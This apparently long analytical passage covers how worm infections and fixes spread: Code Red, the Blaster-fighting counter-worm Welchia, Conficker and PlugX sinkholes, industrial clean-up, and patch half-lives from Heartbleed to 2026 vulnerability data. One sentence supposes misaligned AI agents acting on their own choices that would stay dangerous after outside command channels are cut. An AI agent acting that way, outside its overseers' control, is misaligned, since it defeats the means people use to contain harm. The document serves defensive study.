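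The 20 minutes follows from the worm's speed. A copy that probes ten addresses a second, with 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, finds a target about every 20 minutes. If defenders block each copy sooner than that, it makes fewer than one new copy on average, and the infection dies out. Address blocking is therefore a form of removal that defenders must repeat for every new copy. A content filter works more like an immunising fix that reaches every host at once, so reaction time matters only because the worm spreads freely until the filter is on.

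Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, keeping infections to 10% of hosts required address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. People cannot respond that quickly, so the defence would have to be automatic.

Universal participation is unrealistic too, so the team also placed the vulnerable hosts on a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the Internet on the day of the outbreak, and let only some of those networks filter. With a two-hour reaction time and a worm as fast as Code Red, filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks still let it infect more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts. Filters at the 20 best-connected Internet providers kept it to a minority of those hosts, and filters at the top 40 kept it below 5%. As with fixing hubs, filtering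 at a few well-connected providers worked better than filtering at thousands of customer networks, because the big providers carry other networks' traffic. The top ten alone sat on about 90% of the paths between vulnerable hosts.

Even with filters at 100 providers, the simulation could not contain a worm that made 100 probes a second. The worm could still infect 18% of hosts within a day, however fast the providers reacted. The filters covered 99.7% of the paths between networks but only 98.9% of those between individual hosts. With every path open, a copy of this worm would find about 28 victims an hour, so through the remaining 1.1% it would still find roughly one every three hours. No host recovers in this simulation, so any gap lets the worm keep spreading. Patching would have helped real filters, but only if the filters had slowed the worm to the pace at which people patch.

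### Blaster and Welchia

Worms can also remove other worms. Code Red II, which was unrelated to Code Red despite its name, appeared on 4 August 2001. It used the same flaw and killed Code Red on machines it infected. Its author had set it to expire on 1 October. Paxson describes Code Red returning after that date, "with its predator gone". Code Red II had suppressed the older worm without fixing the flaw, so the suppression ended when Code Red II expired.

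On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in a service found across Windows, and it soon infected at least hundreds of thousands of machines. Microsoft had published a patch about a month earlier. A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi. CBS News reported that Welchia took over a machine, deleted Blaster if it was there, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine.

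Paxson states that most of the infections people blamed on Blaster were really Welchia, so Welchia probably delivered the patch to a great many machines. But according to Johanns, writing on an IT vendor's blog, it worked only on the English, Korean and Chinese versions of Windows, and its author had set it to delete itself at the start of 2004. In 2005, eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reported that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day.

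Welchia, a worm meant to remove Blaster, did more visible damage than Blaster itself. Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, described it as a nightmare for administrators still cleaning up after Blaster. Welchia searched for machines by sending test messages at a very high rate, which clogged networks, whereas Blaster's traffic was light. Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand, and in Kentucky the worm interfered with state computers handling Medicaid and food stamps.

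The best-known victim was the US Navy. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services nearly stopped for 50,000 PCs on the Navy and Marine Corps network. The Navy had spent the previous month testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it that week. "We were erring on the side of caution," said Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers. Security researchers mostly took the incident as an argument against counter-worms, though it could also count as an argument for patching faster. In a mailing-list post that week, Weaver (2003) cited reports that three-quarters of the network had been unusable and said this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for counter-worms.

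### Modelling a cure that spreads itself

Welchia was one badly built program, so its failure doesn't settle whether a better one could work. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, in *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, treat the malicious worm as prey and the counter-worm as a predator. Let M be the share of hosts with the malicious worm, C the share with the counter-worm and S the share that are still open. If the two worms spread at rates β and α, and nobody cleans machines by hand, then

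dM/dt = βMS − αMC

dC/dt = αC(S + M).

The malicious worm can infect only open hosts, while the counter-worm can take over both open and infected hosts and patches them so the malicious worm can't infect them again. The malicious worm shrinks when αC is greater than βS, meaning that it loses hosts to the counter-worm faster than it infects new ones. If each worm starts with one copy among 1,000 hosts, the counter-worm would have to spread about 1,000 times as fast to make the malicious worm shrink from the start. At equal speeds, the malicious worm grows at first, then collapses as the counter-worm becomes common.

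Here αC corresponds to the clearance rate in the SIS model, but it rises as the cure spreads. Eventually every vulnerable host is patched, including those whose owners have never heard of the flaw.

But many hosts catch the malicious worm before then. In simulations of 1,000 hosts, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy found that when both worms started together at the same speed, the malicious one infected up to 35% of hosts at some point. When the counter-worm was twice as fast, the figure was 2%.

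A head start makes this much worse. For two equally fast worms, the equations have an exact solution. If there are k malicious copies for each copy of the counter-worm at the moment of its release, and both are still rare, the share of hosts that the malicious worm ever infects is

1 − ln(1 + k)/k.

This is 31% with no head start (k = 1), a little below the simulated figure. It rises to 89% if 30 malicious copies are already running when the first counter-worm starts.

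Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, reach a harsher result because they doubt that a counter-worm can take over infected hosts. Attackers commonly close the hole they used, to keep rivals out, so a counter-worm that relies on the same hole cannot get in. The two worms can then compete only for vulnerable hosts that neither has infected. If they spread equally fast, the malicious worm ends up with k/(k + 1) of those hosts and keeps them. Weaver and Ellis simulated a worm with 300,000 vulnerable hosts and released the counter-worm when 30 were infected. In the median run, the counter-worm saved fewer than 3% of the hosts.

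| Malicious copies per counter-worm copy at release | Ever infected, if the counter-worm can take over infected hosts | Infected for good, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% |
| 30 | 89% | 97% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

A late start makes a counter-worm nearly useless unless it can take over infected hosts, in which case it eventually clears them all. In 2003 Welchia could take over hosts infected with Blaster and remove it, but Blaster's author could have prevented this. A counter-worm could also spread faster than the worm it fights, but Weaver and Ellis point out that the malicious worm's author can copy any technique that makes it faster.

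### The argument over automated cures

The best argument for counter-worms is that they reach machines nobody looks after. Six weeks after Code Red, thousands of hosts were still unpatched, and many of their owners probably did not know they were running the vulnerable software. No advisory or update system reaches a machine that nobody has enrolled in one. A counter-worm finds it within hours, using the same search as the malicious worm. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed automatically converting a captured worm into a counter-worm, and simulated the method on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, another fast worm of 2003. On this view, a vulnerable machine will end up with an uninvited program either way, and the only choice is which one. Researchers have since revived the idea as curing messages that AI agents pass to one another.

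In *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, Provos (2004) looked for a cure that would not have to spread. He set up decoy machines that wait for an infected host to probe them and then immunise that host. A worm that probes at random meets decoys and vulnerable hosts in proportion to their numbers, so with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and D decoy addresses, each copy makes about 360,000/D new copies before it meets a decoy. More than 360,000 decoy addresses would therefore be enough to contain Code Red, if every meeting led to a cure. The block that Moore and colleagues monitored had nearly 17 million addresses. Decoys also send nothing to uninfected machines, which avoids most of the congestion that Welchia caused. However, a decoy still has to get into the infected machine without its owner's consent, and it fails if the worm has closed the security hole.

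Most of Weaver and Ellis's objections to counter-worms are about control. Administrators test patches before installing them because a bad patch can break a critical system, but a counter-worm written during an outbreak would be untested. A mistake in its targeting would spread it to machines its author never meant to touch. The best worm detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day, and any of these could have released an automatic counter-worm. Breaking into other people's computers is also a crime in most countries, whatever the intention, and a government that did it across a border might provoke retaliation. Paxson, reviewing the options for automatic defence, thought generating counter-worms automatically was as crazy as it sounded, although he thought generating patches automatically was less crazy than it sounded.

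These objections are weaker inside a network with a single owner. In *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, Nicol and Liljenstam suggest that companies and government agencies could use active defences on their own networks immediately. Weaver and Ellis reply that an owner who can authorise a counter-worm can instead install patch-management software, which updates every enrolled machine and no others. This software can also be faster than any worm because it doesn't have to search for its targets.

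That reply is convincing for managed networks, but it does not address the unmanaged machines that were the reason for wanting a counter-worm. Weaver and Ellis credit patch management with "perfect and controlled coverage", but they mean coverage of the machines that have the software, and coverage of all vulnerable hosts could be far lower. They also concede that patch management cannot reliably remove a worm that has already disabled a machine's defences.

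Software makers narrowed the gap for home and office PCs by enrolling them in protection by default. eWeek reported that Microsoft found few Blaster infections on PCs with Windows XP Service Pack 2, which turned on an improved firewall by default, and that the vast majority of the service pack's users had also turned on automatic updates. Most home routers and cameras had no such default protection, and rival botnets kept removing one another from them.

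## Conficker and PlugX: worms that outlived their operators

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in 2008, and a version of the spying program PlugX that spreads on USB flash drives both had operators who meant to send them orders. The operators lost control of Conficker and apparently abandoned PlugX, but both worms kept spreading for years. No attacker was adapting to the defence by then, so the outcome depended on the software and the people cleaning it up.

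As with Code Red and Blaster, the patch came before the worm. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 23 October 2008, and attackers were using it within a week, according to *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016). Conficker followed about a month later. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. In the well-mixed model, patching the other two-thirds would stop a worm only if its R0 was below 3.

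The patch also blocked only one of the worm's routes. On 29 December 2008, an update let Conficker spread to patched machines through USB drives and through shared network folders with weak passwords. In the terms used earlier, the update lowered the patch's efficacy. The worm also switched off Windows Update and popular antivirus products and blocked security websites, so automatic fixes had the most trouble reaching infected machines. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines caught Conficker again after a restart. It responded with a "vaccination" tool that immunised machines against the first three variants, whereas earlier tools had only removed copies.

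### Cutting Conficker off from its authors

Each infected machine tried to contact 250 newly generated domain names a day for new instructions. The worm's operators needed to register only one of them, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. Even if defenders had blocked each name with 99.9% reliability, they would have missed at least one on more than one day in five.

In late January 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's naming system, formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the domain names on the worm's list before the worm's authors could use them. Researchers had already worked out how the worm generated the list. According to Asghari and colleagues, the group mostly succeeded. Two small errors in March let the worm's authors update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 names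 a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April those machines installed a fake antivirus program, which nearly a million people paid for. Police in several countries arrested members of the gang behind it in 2011, but by then the worm's authors had long since lost control of most of the botnet.

According to an independent review published in January 2011 and summarised by SecurityWeek, the group's greatest achievement was stopping the author from using the botnet for wider damage, and its greatest failure was being unable to clean the infected machines, although full clean-up may have been an unrealistic goal.

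Blocking the update channel disarmed the worm but did not change how fast it spread or how fast people removed it. The infected machines became carriers, hosts whose harmful behaviour has been suppressed but which still pass on the infection. In most of the countries that Asghari and colleagues studied, the number of Conficker infections kept growing until around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the blocking began.

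### Counting machines from a sinkhole

The evidence for this comes from sinkholes, servers run by defenders that receive the traffic infected machines would otherwise send to their controllers. Once the Working Group held the domain names, it could point them at its own servers and log the Internet address and time of every contact. Asghari and colleagues obtained the logs for February 2009 to September 2014. They reasoned that changes in the later numbers mostly reflected clean-up, because the attackers were gone and every patch was already available.

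Counting addresses, however, is a poor way to count infected machines. The sinkhole logged 223 million addresses in 2009, whereas Senki's *Conficker Working Group* puts the number of infected systems that October at just over seven million. Many Internet providers periodically change their customers' addresses, so one machine can appear under dozens. In Germany an address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months, so a weekly count of addresses would have greatly overstated the number of infected machines in Germany. When several machines share an address, the count is too low.

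Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the average number of addresses per hour, since few addresses change in so short a period. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but this hardly affects the measured rate of decline. They divided the counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers and discarded sudden dips, most of which occurred when the sinkhole went down. They also dropped India, where providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where something seemed to be filtering the traffic, which left 62 countries.

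### A slow decline

They then fitted a curve in two pieces to each country. Up to the peak, at time T, the number of infected machines follows

K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where r is the early growth rate, K is the ceiling the infection approaches, and t₀ is the time at which it reaches half of K. After the peak, it follows

He^(−δ(t − T)),

where H is the height of the peak and δ is the rate of decline. The team had tried standard epidemic models first. The basic one fitted reasonably well, but it assumes that no machine is infected twice, which was untrue of Conficker, and in some countries very different parameters fitted equally well. The two-piece curve makes no claim about why the numbers move, and it accounted for at least 95% of the variation in every country.

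The median rate of decline was 0.009 a week, or 37% a year, so the infection took about 18 months to halve. In the slowest countries it shrank by 23% a year, and in the fastest by more than half. At the median rate, a million infected machines would take almost 30 years to dwindle to one.

Later counts roughly fit the curve. Asghari and colleagues estimated that nearly a million machines were still infected in late 2014, which implies around 630,000 a year later. DomainTools reported that sinkholes routinely recorded over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared, and Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* gave the Working Group's estimate as over 600,000. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reported a much larger number for 2017, when the antivirus company Trend Micro tallied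 more than 2.5 million infections. That figure counts infections rather than infected machines, so it may include the same machine repeatedly.

The decline equals clean-ups minus new infections, and a sinkhole cannot measure the two separately. A loss of 0.9% a week could mean that owners cleaned 0.9% of infected machines and no others caught the worm. It could also mean that they cleaned 10% while new infections replaced 9.1%. In the second case the effective reproduction number is 0.91, and if the clean-up rate fell by a tenth, to 9%, the infection would start growing again. Some of Conficker's decline probably fits the second case, since two North American Internet providers told the researchers that certain customers caught the worm again soon after cleaning it.

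### What the national clean-up programmes achieved

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes against botnets. Typically, a centre collected data on infected machines, passed it to Internet providers so that they could warn their customers, and offered removal tools through a website or call centre. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries than in those without such programmes. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed more than half the time (p = 0.54).

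Because one side of the comparison had so few countries, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The German centre's staff said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. In nearly all of these countries, most infected machines were on the networks of consumer Internet providers, which the programmes targeted, so poor targeting alone does not explain the result. German and Dutch participants said they had passed the Conficker data on. The researchers suspect that some providers did little with it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous, which would mean that disarming the worm had removed much of the reason to clean it up.

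Very little else predicted a faster decline either, but some factors did predict the height of the peak. Peaks were higher in countries where more computers ran Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable versions. Among users of those versions, infections were 5.5 times as common in countries with a lot of unlicensed software as in countries with little, and 2.2 times as common where information technology was poorly developed as where it was well developed. Each comparison holds the other factor constant, and together the two factors explain 78% of the variation. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable their copy, so much of the effect of piracy may come from missing patches.

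The team tested whether Conficker declined because people were replacing their computers. Replacing an XP machine with one running Windows 7, which was not vulnerable, is an immunising fix even if the owner has never heard of the worm. Countries that moved off XP and Vista faster tended to lose Conficker faster, but the correlation was weak, at 0.26. In many countries, Conficker shrank more slowly than the use of XP and Vista did.

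That is odd if most infections ended because owners replaced their machines. Asghari and colleagues conclude that people with infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade. Reinfection of some old machines that owners had cleaned could have produced the same pattern. Under either explanation, a fix that spreads steadily through all machines reaches the infected ones late.

### PlugX and the sinkhole that cost seven dollars

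Attackers have used PlugX to control other people's computers since at least 2008. The version that spreads by itself dates from 2020, and researchers link it to Mustang Panda, a Chinese hacking group. It copies itself onto flash drives plugged into an infected computer and reaches the next computer when somebody opens the drive there. It can therefore get into networks with no Internet connection and travel as far as people carry the drives. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes a new variant that drew attention in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and turned up in Ghana, 10,000 miles away, the following January.

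The French security company Sekoia thinks this version infected more machines than its operators could manage, so they abandoned its control server. In September 2023 Sekoia took over the server's old Internet address for $7 and turned it into a sinkhole. Sekoia's *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reported that more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries had contacted the sinkhole within six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day.

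SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* adds that Sekoia saw an average of 20,000 new infections a day. Most of these were probably computers that were already infected and had changed address, since the worm gives its victims no identifying number. If all 20,000 were new and the total held steady at around 100,000, the average infection would last five days, which is unlikely when most owners have no idea that they have PlugX. The true number of infected computers is almost certainly well below 2.5 million, but it could be above 100,000, since some are switched off on any given day.

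Because Sekoia held the address, it could also send commands to infected computers, and it worked out two ways to clean them. The simpler one used a self-delete command built into the worm. A single reply from the sinkhole, the same for every victim, removed PlugX from the computer but left it on any flash drive. The second method sent a small program that cleaned the computer and any infected drive plugged in at that moment, and moved the owner's files on the drive back to where they belonged. Aimé and Meslay called this method very intrusive, because it rearranged folders and deleted data on people's drives.

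Both methods remove PlugX, but neither stops the computer from catching it again when somebody opens another infected drive. The simpler method was safer but could leave an infected drive plugged into the cleaned computer, while the more thorough one altered private files without the owner's consent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, the campaign mostly used the simpler method.

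### How much of PlugX the removals reached

Sekoia offered national authorities the means to send either command rather than acting on its own authority, because deleting software from strangers' computers raises legal problems in every country where those computers are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records, 22 showed interest in removing the worm and ten went ahead. French prosecutors began the operation on 18 July 2024. By Sekoia's final count, which The Hacker News (2024) reported that December, it had sent 59,475 clean-up payloads to 5,539 addresses.

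In the United States, the FBI worked under nine successive court warrants, the first from August 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks when the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. By comparison, at least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to an FBI figure repeated in Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025).

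| Operation | Reached | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries | 5,539 addresses | 2.5 million addresses seen in six months | 0.2% |
| Ten countries | 5,539 addresses | 90,000–100,000 addresses seen per day | about 6% |
| United States | 4,258 computers and networks | 45,000 US addresses seen since September 2023 | 9.5% |

The first share is too low, because the 2.5 million counts machines again when their addresses change. The second is probably too high, since the 5,539 addresses accumulated over months and the daily count leaves out computers that were off. The US share compares machines with addresses. If the average infected machine had used three addresses over the period, there would have been only 15,000 machines and the FBI would have reached 28% of them. The two operations' totals may also overlap, so adding them could double-count some infections.

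Even a 28% reduction is small. A growing population would recover from it in less than half the time it takes to double, and the cleaned computers could still be reinfected. Some clean-ups may not have lasted. Sekoia sent an average of nearly 11 payloads to each address, though a computer that has deleted the worm should stop contacting the sinkhole. Several infected computers sharing an address would explain part of this, and so would drives that kept reinfecting cleaned computers.

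A single reply was enough to clean a computer, and Sekoia could have sent one to every computer that contacted its server. Coverage was still low, mainly because the countries requesting removal were not the most infected ones and some had approved only particular networks or addresses, as Sekoia explained in a 26 December 2024 update to its report, quoted by The Hacker News.

### Copies that are offline

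A delete command cannot reach an infected flash drive while it is unplugged. Aimé and Meslay judged that spreading by flash drive made PlugX "nearly unstoppable". An unplugged drive can hold a working copy for years, and no count of infections includes it during that time. If there are 1,000 such drives and people plug in half of the remaining ones each year, it takes about ten years to get down to the last drive. A sinkhole that kept sending the delete command could clean each connected computer soon after a drive infected it, but it would have to run for that whole decade, and the US warrants covered about five months.

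Conficker is also still spreading in factories and other industrial sites 18 years after it appeared, according to *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026), by Carhart and Hoff of the industrial security company Dragos. Many of the computers at these sites run Windows XP or something older, and the equipment they control is meant to last for decades. Installing a patch may require the manufacturer's approval and a shutdown that happens only once or twice a year, and few antivirus products still run on machines that old. In the blog post *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart writes that companies often discover between 10 and 70 different worms when they start monitoring such a network.

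Clients sometimes call Dragos after a second or third clean-up has failed. According to Carhart and Hoff, the usual mistake is to clean the machines that are visible and online and then declare success. A single missed machine can bring the infection back and force the company to repeat the whole clean-up. Their examples are a spare control computer in storage, a maintenance laptop kept in a cabinet between visits, and a contractor's programming device that has just been plugged in at another site. Backups can be infected too, in which case restoring a broken machine from them brings the worm back.

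The recommended first step is to close the routes of spread before cleaning anything, by restricting traffic between parts of the network, locking down shared folders and screening every drive and laptop that comes in. Cleaning then starts with the machines that have the most connections, such as file servers, for the same reason that fixing hubs first works in the network models. Monitoring has to continue through a normal round of maintenance and contractor visits, because that is when offline copies of the worm return.

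An isolated network can even shield a worm from a fix that works elsewhere. WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted people's files, first checked for a certain domain name and stopped if it found it. A researcher registered that name, which brought the outbreak on the Internet largely under control. Carhart and Hoff point out that a copy on a network with no outside connection cannot find the name, so it keeps spreading there.

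Isolation and tight control can also help. CyOTE (2025), a programme at Idaho National Laboratory that studies attacks on industrial systems, describes how Conficker got into the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany, probably on a USB drive. The plant's internal network had no Internet connection, so the worm could not spread to machines outside or give an attacker a way in. The response included wiping the worm from every infected system and scanning all the others. This was possible because a single owner controlled all the machines, which was never true of Conficker on the Internet.

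It is uncertain how common such infections are. Carhart and Hoff call them representative of a large portion of the world's industry, but they see the companies that ask for help. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat Landscape for Industrial Automation Systems Q4 2025* (2026) reports that the company's software blocked worms of all kinds on 1.6% of industrial computers in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.26% in the previous quarter. That is probably an underestimate for old equipment, because it excludes computers that cannot run the software.

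The industrial cases also suggest that Conficker's steady decline could not last. Office computers are replaced every three to seven years, according to Carhart and Hoff, whereas a control system from 2003 may still be running today. Suppose that of a million machines infected in late 2014, 990,000 were in a group that shrank by 37% a year and 10,000 were industrial machines whose numbers fell by 4% a year. By late 2026, about 3,900 of the first group and 6,100 of the industrial machines would be left. Because the machines that are replaced sooner drop out first, the overall decline slows and the remaining infections are harder to remove.

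### Leaving disarmed copies in place

There is a good case that disarming Conficker was enough, at least for a time, given how hard the last copies are to find. The Working Group kept most of a botnet of millions out of its creators' control within months, while removal is still unfinished after more than 15 years. Cleaning also carries risks. Carhart and Hoff have seen hurried clean-ups crash industrial systems that had run for years with a dormant infection. They accept that leaving an infection in place can be the right decision if the owner records the reasons, keeps monitoring it and agrees in advance on what would change the decision.

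But a disarmed worm can still do harm. Conficker still uses memory and network capacity, which ageing equipment may be short of, and an infected machine is usually open to other attacks. When Asghari and colleagues compared sinkhole records for Conficker and GameOver Zeus, a newer criminal botnet, 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Shared and changing addresses distort that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap, even though each botnet had infected only a small percentage of all broadband users.

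Disarming Conficker also worked as well as it did because its operators had to reach the infected machines to use them. Misaligned AI agents that choose their own actions would not need a controller, so cutting off outside instructions would leave much more of the danger in place.

A worm stays disarmed only while defenders keep control of whatever its operators used to command it. PlugX's operators let their server's address lapse, and a security company bought it for a few dollars. Another buyer could have sent the infected computers any command. Asghari and colleagues recommend that future clean-up programmes support sinkholes for the long term, and perhaps pay for them. At the rate Conficker declined, that support would have to last for decades.

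## How fast fixes spread, from Heartbleed to hosted AI models

How fast a fix spreads depends largely on who has to install it. Conficker infections took about 18 months to halve, although the patch was available to everyone. The owner of a website must learn about a flaw, find the affected servers and patch them. A browser maker can send an update to every running copy of its browser, and a company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can replace the model for all its users without changing anything on their machines.

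Patching speed is usually measured by the patch half-life, the time it takes to patch half of the hosts that are still vulnerable. With a half-life of ten days, 50% of hosts would be unpatched after ten days, 25% after twenty and about 12% after thirty. Real patching often starts this way, then slows or nearly stops while some hosts are still vulnerable.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and private encryption keys. The OpenSSL project announced the flaw and released a patch on 7 April 2014. Heartbleed was not a worm, so the data on how people patched it are not complicated by reinfections, as the records of Code Red and Conficker are.

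*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 24% to 55% of encrypted sites in the top million were vulnerable at first. The range is wide because many owners patched before anyone could scan their sites. After 22 hours, only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none of the top 500 were. By then, 11.5% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, so owners had fixed at least half of the vulnerable sites, and perhaps four-fifths.

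Most of the patching happened within about two weeks. On 4 June, 3.1% of sites were still vulnerable, so between 6% and 13% of the originally vulnerable sites had gone two months without the patch, despite worldwide news coverage. The true share was slightly higher because the scanner missed up to about one in ten vulnerable servers.

A few companies had a large effect on the number of vulnerable servers. Two days after the announcement, ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting companies, contained over half of all vulnerable servers. On 22 and 23 April, several of these companies patched many of their machines, and the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in 24 hours, a bigger drop than in the previous 13 days.

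A full scan on 24 April found 588,686 hosts still vulnerable. Of these, 56% were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, and Durumeric and colleagues thought that many of the devices' administrators probably had no way to patch them at the time.

For the other hosts, they tested whether a direct warning would help. They randomly split the responsible network operators into two groups and emailed each operator in one group a list of its vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of the warned operators had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of those not yet warned. All seventeen operators who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some patching. They mostly said that they did not control the remaining vulnerable machines or that their own scans had missed them. The survey was small, but it suggests that a list of the missed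 machines would have helped more than further publicity.

Patching stopped further leaks, but an attacker who had already copied a site's private key could still use it to impersonate the site. The owner therefore also had to create a new key, get a new certificate (the file that vouches for the key to browsers) and have the old certificate revoked. Among sites that were still vulnerable after two days, 73% of hosts had the patch a month later, but only 10% of sites had replaced their certificates. Of those that had, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen. Fewer than 9% of these sites therefore had a new key.

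*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) gives a somewhat better figure, perhaps because it includes the owners who acted in the first two days. After three weeks, owners had replaced up to 27% of vulnerable certificates.

### Forgotten copies on ordinary computers

Internet scans find servers but reveal little about the programs on people's own computers. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, studied those programs using five years of records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows machines, covering 1,593 flaws in ten common programs. The median time to patch half of the vulnerable machines was 45 days, but it ranged from 15 days for the Chrome browser to 247 for Adobe Flash, with Microsoft Word at 79 and Adobe Reader at 188. On machines with tools that security analysts use, the median was 18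 days.

Attackers were usually faster than this. Nappa and colleagues could date the first known exploit (a working method of attack) for 54 of the flaws. In the median case, at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch by that date. The true share was probably lower, since databases often record exploits after attackers have begun using them.

A machine could also remain vulnerable after its owner installed the patch. Adobe Reader and Adobe Air contained their own copies of the Flash code, so an owner who updated Flash could still have an old copy elsewhere. About half of the machines with the Flash browser plug-in also had Air. Installing an old program, such as one bundled with a printer driver, could make a patched machine vulnerable again.

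### A ceiling on coverage

Suppose owners never patch a share u of the vulnerable hosts and patch the rest with half-life h. After time t, the unpatched share is

u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h).

Coverage, the share of all vulnerable hosts with the patch, rises towards 1 − u but can never exceed it. In the well-mixed model, a perfect patch has to reach more than 1 − 1/R0 of vulnerable hosts to stop an infection. Patching alone can therefore succeed only if u is below 1/R0. The sites still unpatched in June would have been enough to sustain a worm that used Heartbleed if its R0 was above a value somewhere between 8 and 18.

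When the ceiling is high enough, the time needed to reach the critical coverage is

t = h × log₂[(1 − u)/(1/R0 − u)].

The table gives this time in half-lives.

| R0 | All hosts eventually patched | 3% never patched | 9% never patched | 20% never patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | never |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.5 | never |
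| 20 | 4.3 | 5.6 | never | never |

The wait grows sharply as the critical coverage approaches the ceiling. At an R0 of 10, the time needed doubles if 9% of hosts never get the patch, because nearly all the rest must have it. Faster patching shortens the half-life but doesn't help in the cells marked "never", where defenders have to reach hosts that the normal process misses. An imperfect patch lowers the ceiling further. With the same 9% unpatched, a perfect patch can stop an infection with an R0 of up to 11, but a patch with efficacy 0.9 works only up to an R0 of about 5.5.

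"Never" is too strong over long periods, since people eventually replace their machines. Over weeks or months, though, recent data fit this pattern reasonably well. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses over a billion records from customers of Qualys, which sells software for tracking flaws. Each record is an instance of one flaw on one machine, and the flaws all come from a list of those known to have been used by attackers, kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and 9% had no near-term prospect of being closed.

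These two figures imply a half-life of about 15 days for the instances that do get fixed. At that speed, patching would take about 47 days to reach the critical coverage for an R0 of 5, and about 100 days for an R0 of 10. These estimates are rough because the records pool many different flaws and come from organisations that pay for help with patching. Machines that nobody tracks are probably patched more slowly.

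### More flaws than people can fix

Patching slowed in 2025. In 2024, only 27% of instances were still open after 28 days. In its annual report on data breaches, Verizon found a similar decline among more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, these organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

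SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* describes the previous year's report, in which organisations had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in some of their most exposed equipment, the devices that connect their networks to the Internet.

Individual repairs did not become slower. Abbasi reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, and that organisations closed more instances than in any previous year. The nine days presumably describe single machines that somebody did fix, whereas Verizon's 43 days run until an organisation has dealt with a flaw everywhere. But the number of instances of listed flaws rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years, so staff could fix a smaller share of them. A clean-up team that can remove only a limited number of copies a day has the same problem when the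 number of copies grows.

runZero, another security company, quotes Verizon's suggestion that this might be a "speed of light" for patching. Even the best organisations fix only 30–40% of instances in the first week. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells automated repair, but its data do suggest that hiring more people would not be enough.

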